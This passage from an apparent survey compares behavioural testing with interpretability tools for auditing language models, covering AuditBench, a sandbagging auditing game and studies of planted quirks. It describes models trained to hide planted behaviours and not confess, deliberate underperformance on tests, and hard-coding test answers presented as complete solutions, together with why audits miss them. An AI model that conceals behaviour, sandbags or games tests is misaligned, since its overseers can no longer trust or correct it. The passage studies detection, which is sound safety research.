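A high error rate is less impressive than it sounds, since anyone can raise it by asking harder questions. One group of GPT-5.2's failures was about hyperfine splitting, a detail of a specialised type of spectroscopy that few users would ask about. Human reviewers also found that about 6% of the test cases had a wrong reference answer, so a model can be marked wrong on these for a correct answer.

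ProbeLLM's way of describing failures may be more useful than its error rates. It clusters failures by both the question and the type of mistake. A language model then describes each cluster from a few typical failures and some from the cluster's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. This should help with the misreadings that Johnson and colleagues found, because someone who sees missed stop signs in snow next to snowy ones that were detected is less likely to blame the snow. Human reviewers rated the descriptions 4.3 out of 5 for faithfulness, though a better test would be to write new questions that fit each description and check whether the tested model fails them.

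### Language models and SAEs as readers of outputs

SURF, Evaluation-as-Search and ProbeLLM were not compared with a tool that reads the tested model's activations, so their results can't show that behavioural search does as well. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer such a comparison, because one of its two methods uses an SAE. Both methods start with two models' answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts and produce statements such as "Model A gives shorter answers".

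In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The researchers cluster these differences, and a language model summarises each cluster. In the second, a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes the prompts and answers. An SAE trained on the reader's activations shows which features fire more often on one model's answers, and a language model turns those features into statements.

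The SAE therefore analyses the activations of a separate model as it processes the compared models' outputs, never the compared models' own activations, so both methods are forms of behavioural testing. The study shows whether an SAE analyses outputs better than a language model does, but not whether the compared models' own features would reveal more.

Kempf and colleagues judged the statements by three criteria. The first is generalisation, which they measured on 500 new prompts with two numbers. Frequency is the share of answer pairs to which a statement applies, and accuracy is how often it then picks the right model. Earlier work had combined these into a single score, equivalent to

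frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A statement that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1, as does one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. An auditor would usually care much more about the first. Three language models rated statements from 1 to 5 on the other two criteria, interestingness (how much a confirmed difference would matter to someone using or studying the model) and abstraction (whether a statement is about broad behaviour or details such as punctuation).

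The researchers compared a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice with its base model, a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume the user is female with its base model, and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

| Average score | Language model | SAE on a reader model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen and Gemma | Above 87% | Above 87% |
| Accuracy, Gemini | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Frequency, Gemma | 48.4% | 61.4% |
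| Interestingness, Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, range over the three comparisons | 3.8 to 4.3 | 2.4 to 3.5 |

The two methods differed consistently only in how abstract their descriptions were. For Gemini, the language model identified the newer version's use of tables to organise information, while the SAE method identified more pipe and hyphen characters, which is how a table looks in plain text. Both methods found the fine-tuned Qwen's harmful advice, but only the language model detected that Qwen's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, even though this affected most answers. The language model's statement about harmful advice was always right but applied to only 3.4% of the new pairs, so a ranking by frequency could easily have placed it near the bottom.

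Neither method found the Gemma model's assumption about gender. The model shows it when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it. Even on those, both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption, but they didn't test this.

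### Failures nobody has described

The main objection to behavioural search is that it can miss a trigger outside the inputs it samples, as the Gemma result illustrates. The search also needs a judge that recognises the failure, so the tester may need to know in advance what to look for.

SURF depends heavily on such a description. A search for unnecessary refusals would not look for denials of correct sums. SURF covers triggers better, because it can combine thousands of attributes. For example, some of Dubiński and colleagues' models misbehaved when a prompt asked for a Python string. With a rubric for harmful advice and an attribute for that format, SURF would have a good chance of finding this. But if a quirk comes from a company's private data and no attribute in Tülu 3's prompts resembles it, SURF could find it only by luck. SURF still found many failures in other companies' models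 with these attributes, so this limit may not matter much for common quirks.

Feedback helps only when near misses score higher than complete misses. If a backdoor needs an exact password, the scores can't guide the search until a prompt contains it. The first rounds of 15 SURF runs contain about 5,400 prompts. If 1 in 10,000 such prompts triggers a failure and all others score zero, there is about a 42% chance that at least one run gets a hit in its first round.

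ProbeLLM and Evaluation-as-Search need less advance knowledge of the failure, because ProbeLLM looks for any wrong answer and Evaluation-as-Search looks for anything unfaithful or incomplete. But they work only where there is an answer key or a source document to check against, which rules out failures such as bad advice about a marriage. Both also rely on a language model to write new questions. ProbeLLM's broad steps help by moving away from topics already covered, but they can't reach a trigger that the model writing the questions would never produce.

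Kempf and colleagues' methods need no description of the failure, because they report whatever differs between two models. But they use a fixed set of prompts and don't search for better ones. A natural next step would be to run SURF's loop with a judge that scores how much a fine-tuned model's answer differs from its base model's. This search could find a changed behaviour that nobody had described. It might also spend most of its budget on harmless changes, such as shorter answers, so the judge would need a way to discount known differences.

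## Do internal tools add anything when both kinds of search are allowed?

None of those behavioural searches was compared with a tool that reads the tested model's activations. A fair comparison would have the same tester search the same models with and without an internal tool. If plain prompting already finds a failure, even an accurate internal tool adds nothing by finding it too.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on 56 language models with planted behaviours.

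### 56 models and one auditing agent

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, appear only in certain contexts.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having the behaviour. Many of the resulting models readily admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. They used a milder method, which imitates answers without a confession, and a stronger one (KTO), which also penalises confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training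 against confession gives 56 models.

The tester is an auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the tested model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool:

- Four are prompting tools. Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue plain text without any chat format. The fourth gives the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that runs its own test conversations.
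- Three are scaffolded versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, optionally following a hint from the agent, and the tool returns all the results.
- Five are internal tools. One shows SAE features, and another, the logit lens, turns activations from a late layer into words. A third is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other two steer the model, either towards honesty or towards the state it is in when a prefilled answer has begun a confession.

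The agent investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then lists ten guesses. A judge model counts the run as a success if any of the ten matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

### Success rates with and without internal tools

The three scaffolded tools did best.

| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
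|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Internal tools helped only on the group of models that was easiest to audit.

| Planting method | Training against confession | Average with the five internal tools, compared with plain chat |
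|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9%, compared with 40.2% |
| Conversations | Milder | About the same, near 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower |

The averages understate how well some of the internal tools did, because steering towards honesty did so badly. On the easiest group it scored 11 points below plain chat, which implies that the other four internal tools averaged about 51% there. Over all 56 models, those four averaged between 38% and 39%, slightly better than plain chat. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering were the strongest, while SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group.

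Some of the scaffolded tools' lead may come from letting the agent see more answers. The agent's limit of 25,000 tokens doesn't count what tools return, so one call can supply 100 answers while using almost none of the limit, whereas in plain chat the agent has to write every prompt itself.

The gain also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour will tend to produce similar text when asked to continue a document, and few real fine-tuning sets contain such documents. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind beat plain chat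 by more than 2.1 points.

### A behaviour that SAE features helped to find

The best case for SAEs in AuditBench is a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In the easiest group, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. Some of the features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. They led the agent to ask about AI policy, which revealed that the model was biased against regulating AI in particular.

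This is how feature-directed search is supposed to work. But activation oracles led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each did so in 15. So although the features helped, a tester with a good prompting tool wouldn't have needed them.

In another case, prompting helped and no internal tool did. One model gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this with plain chat. With scaffolded user sampling, in which the model has to write users' messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations (both with the milder training against confession). The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of claiming different employers.

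The design of the internal tools may explain part of this difference. The SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle all return readings from 50 fixed, general questions, and the agent can't run these tools on its own prompts. If a feature fires only when the user mentions Anthropic, it may never appear in those readings. The agent could use features to choose its next question, but it couldn't check which features that question activated. A tester who could alternate between these two steps might do better.

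### Why good evidence didn't always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a model read all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses. In another, a judge that knew the planted behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools that did well on such tests didn't improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this a tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

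One problem is that the agent doesn't use its tools enough, or uses them badly. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model solves this by writing many varied prompts whenever the agent calls the tool.

A noisy tool can also lead the agent away from better ideas. With Petri's transcripts, the agent questioned the model about a third as often as it did with plain chat, and in half of these runs it asked about Petri's hypotheses, such as a desire for self-preservation. It identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with plain chat, but in only 37 with Petri's transcripts. Steering towards honesty was also misleading, because the steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour.

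The third reason is that it is easier to recognise evidence for a known behaviour than to think of the behaviour. One model responds to impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test answers and presenting this as a complete solution. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which are obviously relevant to someone who already knows the behaviour. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed it. The same thing happened with evidence from prompting. Petri's summaries clearly described a model that becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

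All three problems affected prompting tools as well as internal ones, so the gap doesn't show that internal evidence is especially hard to use. But because of the gap, a test in which the judge already knows the behaviour will overstate how much a tool helps someone who doesn't know it.

### Does AuditBench measure the tools or the agent?

AuditBench measures a tool together with the agent using it and the way the tool is packaged. Scaffolding raised text completion from about 35% to 58% without giving it any new kind of access to the model. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that such differences may shrink as agents become more capable.

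Changing how an internal tool was built made an even larger difference. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* replaced AuditBench's honesty steering with a version using a different steering method and new examples for finding the honesty direction. On the models trained on documents, the agent found 83% to 91% of the behaviours with the new tool, compared with 35% to 39% with the original and 42% to 44% without steering. That is about as good as scaffolded text completion on the same kinds of model. But the test left out the models trained on conversations, on which most tools do worse.

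Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe another strong tool in *Introspection Adapters*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into hundreds of versions with known behaviours, then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes each version describe its own behaviour when asked. Anyone can then attach this adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the same base model and ask that version about its behaviour. AuditBench's agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best of the earlier internal tools.

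These figures come from AuditBench's first release. Sheshadri and colleagues later found an error in the training data for the stronger method of training models not to confess, so they retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. The 59% therefore can't be compared directly with the 58.0% for scaffolded text completion in the corrected version. The adapter is an unusual internal tool because it changes the model's weights, but the tester reads only written answers and never learns which features are involved.

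So the ranking of tools in AuditBench could easily change with better engineering. But a poor agent can't fully explain the weak results for SAEs. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used a fixed procedure that always takes the tool's output into account. They fine-tuned 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule, which might depend on whether logging is on and whether a risk score is above 70. Each input has ten fields, and the rule uses one to four of them. One language model reads ten inputs, the tested model's answers to them, and the output of one tool, then writes down a rule. Another uses this rule to predict the tested model's answers to 90 new inputs.

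Zhong and colleagues also varied what prompting could reveal by training some models to explain their real rule, some to give no explanation, and some to give a false one. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, gradients improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points over the ten examples alone. A gradient here measures how much a small change in a field's representation would shift the model between yes and no. SAEs, the logit lens and a circuit-tracing method gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input, while the gradients reflected which fields affected the answer.

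Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what an internal tool can add under ideal use:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here, I is the information about the model's answer that the tool's output adds to the examples, the explanation and the new input. If a faithful explanation already determines the answer, I is zero and no internal tool can help. A gain of 5 points requires only 0.005 nats, less than a hundredth of a bit, so the formula doesn't rule out useful tools when explanations are missing.

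Whether prompting works does seem to depend a lot on how much the model's answers reveal about it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in a set of clinical models and measured how readily each model's answers described its bias. This measure correlated at 0.79 with how often an agent using only prompts found the bias.

Internal tools may therefore add most when a model doesn't disclose the problem and the tester has no other source of information. Anthropic tested its natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. The earlier audit for hidden objectives involved the same kind of motive. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that agents with these descriptions found the motive in only 12% to 15% of runs,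 though that was four to five times as often as the baselines. Dubach adds that anyone with access to the training data could find the motive in seconds with a keyword search.

Evidence on similar tools is mixed. In AuditBench, activation oracles beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites later work in which the oracles gave agents no clear gains.

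### An audit for deliberate underperformance

A model that deliberately does badly on a test gives an auditor who relies on prompting very little evidence, because its answers may look like honest mistakes. This behaviour, called sandbagging, could hide a dangerous ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models and another team work out which were underperforming. A model called Cedar underperformed on many tests, and one called Oak only on a set of computer-security exercises. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

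The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes for deception. Of the five models, they classified only Oak correctly. They wrongly cleared Cedar and were more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was underperforming. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they classified Cedar and one harmless model correctly but no longer suspected Oak, so they finished with two out of five.

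| Method | What it detected | False alarms and misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Suspicious errors by Oak, though a harmless model made similar ones | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, and many false alarms on harmless models |
| Prompting for better performance | An 8-point improvement by Oak on the security exercises | Some harmless models improved more than Cedar did |
| Deception probes | High scores for Cedar on many tests | Double negatives set off the probes, and the probes didn't work on Oak |
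| Training on one correct answer | Large improvements by Cedar | Harmless models sometimes improved too, in one case by 10 points |

The probes indicated Cedar's behaviour better than any prompting method did, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on them. They couldn't be sure what the probes were detecting, and the false alarms added to their doubt. One false alarm came from comparing a harmless model's scores with those from a small set of ordinary conversations, and it disappeared when the researchers used a larger, more varied set. So a tool-to-agent gap can also occur when the auditors are people.

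Training on a correct answer was the most effective method. The auditors fine-tuned the model on one example of a task done well and looked for a jump in its score. They ran out of time to try this on Oak, but it would probably have caught Oak too, since Oak's score on the security exercises rose by 35 points in a later check. The method counts as an internal tool because it needs access to the weights, but its evidence is a test score and it doesn't use any of the model's features. Its success therefore supports giving auditors access to the weights more than it supports feature-directed search.

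Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after they knew the answers, and say they still largely disagree about whether SAEs would have helped. Their results give some support to both sides. Some of the most active features in Cedar and Oak were for programming errors, hedging and refusal, and such features were less prominent in the original Llama model. In Cedar, a feature for admitting that information might be wrong was relatively more active on tests than in ordinary chat.

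But that feature was not among the most active, so the auditors might never have noticed it. Its strength was only weakly related to how much Cedar underperformed. The comparisons that made it look suspicious also relied on the original Llama and on a version of Cedar performing at full ability, neither of which the auditors had. The original Llama's most active feature on the tests was for refusing unethical requests, although it refused nothing. Auditors who saw this in an unknown model might well have wrongly concluded that it was underperforming.

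Shenoy and colleagues later tried a version of their adapter on Cedar and Oak. With it attached, the two models described some form of underperformance in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that don't underperform. The difference is a real signal, but the answers didn't identify the specific behaviour, and a single such answer would be weak evidence that a model underperforms.

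### Predicting GPT-2's errors from its activations

A simpler use of a model's internals is to predict which of its answers are wrong. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". It got 61 of 300 prompts wrong. The researchers recorded its activations at layer 8 and passed them through an SAE with 24,576 features.

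They used AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well each predictor separated failures from successes. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1.

| What the predictor reads | AUC |
|---|---|
| The SAE feature most strongly associated with failure | 0.839 |
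| The 100 SAE features most strongly associated with failure | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 SAE features | 0.933 |
| The 768 raw activation values, without an SAE | 0.929 |

The first figure is easy to reproduce. The top feature fired on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. There are 61 × 239 = 14,579 ways to pair a failure with a success. In 42 × 236 = 9,912 of them, the feature fires only on the failure. In another 4,610, it fires on both or on neither, and if we treat these as ties,

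AUC ≈ (9,912 + ½ × 4,610) / 14,579 ≈ 0.84

A plain linear probe on the raw activations did better than this one feature and about as well as 100 features. The SAE therefore did not make the predictions more accurate, unlike in the CLIP experiments, where SAE features beat raw activations by a few points. Its advantage is that its features have readable labels.

An automatic labelling system had described the top feature as being about cryptographic keys, but the feature was responding to the words "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone handed over "the keys", and on only 19 of the other 255. Removing the feature from the activations didn't help, as accuracy on the 45 prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. In the four new sets of prompts the researchers generated, "the keys" still caused failures at least 75% of the time, but the original feature no longer ranked first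 in any of them. A tester could have found the same problem without the SAE by counting the errors for each object.

A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that a predictor will be useful when failures are rare. The top feature fires on 69% of failures and about 1.3% of successes. If those rates held for a model that failed on 1 input in 10,000, the model would fail on about 1 in 180 of the inputs where the feature fired. That is a large improvement on random testing, but nearly all the inputs flagged by the feature would still be successes.

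Discovering a new kind of failure is harder. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used 61 known failures to rank the features and train the probe, and a predictor trained on old failures will mostly recognise inputs that resemble them. In their full set, 146 features differed significantly between failures and successes, but only 5 did after they set aside the prompts about keys. Real differences would be harder to detect with only 19 failures left, but most of the 146 features were probably tracking the problem with keys, which was already easy to see.

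## Do results on planted behaviours hold for errors that arise by themselves?

AuditBench, Pando and the sandbagging audit all scored their tools on behaviours that researchers had planted. GPT-2's error with "the keys" is an exception, because nobody trained the model to make it. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model on narrow data, which may leave an imprint in the activations that an ordinary error does not. If so, internal tools will perform better on test models than on real ones. Narrow training may also damage a model in other ways, which could raise or lower the scores.

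### Sixty-one models matched on their quirks

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They built 61 models from two small language models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each model has one of three harmless quirks: it gives false information about baking cakes, favours Italian dishes when food comes up, or mentions submarines whenever the subject is military.

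Szablewski and colleagues planted each quirk in seven ways. Six start from a finished model and train it on example conversations, on invented documents or with direct preference optimization (DPO), each with or without an equal amount of ordinary data. The seventh, which they call integrated, puts the quirk into the model's own preference training. OLMo's developers have published the 378,301 pairs of answers they used for that stage, so Szablewski and colleagues changed or added less than 2.5% of the pairs and ran the stage again. This is closer to how Tülu 3 learned to reject true premises, from a small share of its ordinary training data.

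The models also had to show their quirks equally often. If a tool found the submarine quirk in a model that mentions submarines in 90% of its military answers, but missed it in one that does so in 30%, either the training method or the strength of the quirk could explain the difference. The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions of a quirk showed it about equally often. On 435 new prompts about the relevant topic, nearly every version came within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. In OLMo, the integrated versions stated false baking facts in 30.6% of answers, favoured Italian food in 11.5% and mentioned submarines in 80.5%. The unaltered model's rates were 3.2%, 3.0% and 20.7%. AuditBench didn't match its models this way, so some of the differences between its training methods may come from how strongly each model shows its behaviour.

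The quirks appeared in an average of only 0.14% of answers to prompts about other subjects. A language model that read ordinary answers to unrelated prompts could rarely guess the quirk. The exceptions were OLMo models that had learned the submarine quirk from documents. The researchers left all the document-trained submarine models out of their main results.

### Same quirk, different readability

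One of the tools they tested was the activation oracle, which AuditBench had also included. They used it in four steps:

1. Run the altered model and its ancestor on 20 prompts that have nothing to do with the quirk, and subtract the ancestor's activations from the altered model's.
2. Insert these differences into the oracle's own activations and ask it to describe the information they contain.
3. Give the descriptions to another language model that doesn't know the quirk, and have it name what the training changed.
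4. Have a judge compare this answer with the real quirk.

They also tried steering with the average difference, and turning it into words with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens is a newer version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how successive layers represent information.

The results varied widely between models with the same quirk. The table shows OLMo models with the submarine quirk. The last column gives the total probability of quirk-related words among the 100 most likely words, as measured by the logit lens at the final layer.

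| How the researchers planted the quirk | Military answers that mention submarines | Probability of related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Later DPO, with ordinary data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Later DPO, without ordinary data | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Example conversations, with ordinary data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Example conversations, without ordinary data | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The model trained only on example conversations mentioned submarines slightly less often than the integrated one, yet the logit lens gave related words about 20 times as much probability in the conversation-trained model. If a benchmark had included only one of these models, the logit lens's score would have depended on which one.

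The order of the training methods also changed from quirk to quirk and from tool to tool, and sometimes when the researchers switched from OLMo to Gemma. Submarine models trained on fully invented examples were harder to read than those trained on examples adapted from existing datasets. Adding ordinary data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to identify in two, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, however, it had reliably weakened the traces. Chance seems to explain little of this variation, because shuffling the training data hardly changed the results. But the researchers tried this only on the cake models, which the tools generally read poorly.

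### Integrated and distilled models

The integrated models were usually among the hardest to read. They had the lowest or second-lowest score for almost every quirk with activation oracles and steering, on both OLMo and Gemma. The Italian food quirk was an exception with the logit lens.

Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation. They had a "teacher" model with the quirk answer a set of prompts, then trained a clean "student" model on the answers. The student always came from the other model family, to avoid subliminal learning, in which a model passes on traits through hidden signals in its data. The researchers matched students to teachers on how often the quirk showed.

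| Models | Correct identifications with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated method only | 10.8% |
| Distilled from teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Across all students of trained teachers, the average was 16.3%. One possible explanation is that the original training data has an unnatural style, which the tools detect along with the quirk. A student learns the quirk only from its teacher's normal answers, so it doesn't learn that style. But distillation doesn't always hide a quirk. Quirks were easier to detect in students whose teacher was a clean model following a written instruction to show the quirk, though some of these students also showed it more often on unrelated prompts.

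The researchers also tried SAEs, but the signal was so weak that they left it out of the main results. They took the 150 features that rose most between the original Gemma and each of 12 altered versions, and counted how many had labels related to the quirk. To estimate chance matches, they also counted labels related to a quirk the model didn't have. On general prompts, only one of the 12 models scored above this chance level, and only barely (6.2% against 5.7%). On prompts about military subjects, all five submarine models did, but a tester would have to know the right subject to choose those prompts. The test used a single dictionary of 16,384 features at one layer of a small model, so larger SAEs might do better.

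These results support the suspicion that common test models make internal tools look better than they are, since scores were usually lower on the models whose training was most like ordinary training. They don't show whether the tools beat prompting, because the tester in this study never asked about the quirk's topic. Anyone who asked ten military questions would probably notice if a model mentioned submarines in eight answers and its ancestor mentioned them in two. The quirks in the integrated models were also still planted. The researchers wrote the examples and changed only one stage of training, and quirks that enter earlier may look different.

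### Damage from narrow training

A test model can also be unrealistic because training has damaged its other abilities. *How to train your model organism* proposes checking whether a model with a planted behaviour keeps its general knowledge and chat quality, and whether its reasoning and activations still resemble the base model's. To test reasoning, a judge tries to tell apart the two models' written solutions to maths problems.

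The paper applied these checks to 80 of the Pando models, which had learned to answer yes or no by a hidden rule. The released models scored 85.7% of the base model's level on chat quality and 46.7% on natural reasoning. In one example, a model asked to explain its decision gave no reason. Retraining the models with DPO on the same rules recovered much of the loss. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had improved most. Pando's poor results for the logit lens may therefore partly reflect damage to the models, though the evidence for this is only a correlation.

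The paper reports a similar pattern in 19 of the quirk models from Szablewski and colleagues. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly the logit lens showed its quirk (a rank correlation of 0.76). So damage can make an internal tool look worse than it would on an undamaged model, whereas an easily readable imprint would make it look better. But the direction varied among the clinical models with planted biases. The Jacobian lens showed more about a racial bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias in models with better chat quality.

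Narrow training doesn't always leave a readable trace either. The paper scored the models with a version of the Activation Difference Lens, on a scale where 100% means that none of the words the lens produced related to the planted behaviour. Clinical models trained without chat data scored at least 98.9%, while cake models trained on documents scored 75% to 78%.

The paper recommends that people who build test models use DPO rather than training on example answers, because DPO preserves more of the base model. It advises against mixing in chat data by default. In all six comparisons, mixing made the clinical models' reasoning easier to tell from the base model's, partly because the models copied the chat data's formatting. This conflicts with the earlier advice to hide traces by mixing, so a researcher may have to choose between natural activations and natural reasoning.

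The paper also recommends merging the trained model back towards its base:

W = (1 − q) W_base + q W_trained

Here the Ws are the models' weights, and q is a number between 0 and 1. The planted behaviour is at full strength when q = 1 and gone when q = 0. One model's age bias appeared about as often at q = 0.8 as at full strength, but too rarely to count as planted at q = 0.6 and below. As q fell, medical accuracy and natural reasoning recovered. A developer could therefore keep the behaviour while undoing some of the damage, but would still have to decide which behaviour to plant.

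### How CHIVE explains errors nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoid planting anything. Their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for odd behaviour in ordinary models and works out its cause by editing prompts. It has four steps:

1. Sampling. Run the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, and collect 30 answers to each.
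2. Screening. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. CHIVE continues with prompts that score at least 3, if the behaviour occurs in at least 30% of answers. The screener also writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to detect the behaviour in a single answer.
3. Investigation. An agent thinks of possible causes and tests each one by editing the prompt, collecting 30 new answers and measuring how often the behaviour now occurs. It usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments.
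4. Verification. A judge checks whether each edit changed what it was meant to change, and scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. CHIVE keeps those with an average of at least 8.

In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google, to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max - 1, then adds min. With max = 10 and min = 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, for example by giving it as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 answers.

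The other edits narrowed down the cause.

| Change to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
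| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

Names that suggest the two ends of a range mislead Gemma, mainly when they occur together. The agent found this spurious feature without examining Gemma's activations. An investigation cost about $1.90 in Opus fees, and a run on 4,714 prompts produced 1,408 investigations for Gemma.

This is good evidence that behavioural testing can find and explain natural errors. But CHIVE's 30% threshold limits it to errors that are common on particular prompts, so it would miss one that appears in one out of a thousand answers to the same prompt. CHIVE also doesn't run the base model, so its results can't show whether fine-tuning created an error or left it in place.

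### No gain in predicting the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's results to test three internal tools. They turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points (true claims) or at most 15 (false claims). They also removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once or the result couldn't be reproduced. This left 682 true and 612 false claims about Gemma.

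A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It then did the same with up to five calls to one of the tools:

- With an activation oracle, it chose a part of the conversation and asked a question about the activations there.
- With a natural language autoencoder, it received a description of the activation at each of up to 32 positions.
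- With an SAE, it received labels for the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 positions.

The researchers repeated the test with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The table shows how well each predictor separated true claims from false ones, measured by AUC.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
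| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With an SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The tools also didn't help on a second model, Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, or on the unfiltered set of 4,433 claims about Gemma. Allowing more tool calls made no difference, and neither did having another model spend a night improving the instructions for each tool. Members of the team had helped develop activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, so poor use of the tools is a less likely explanation, though the team doesn't rule it out.

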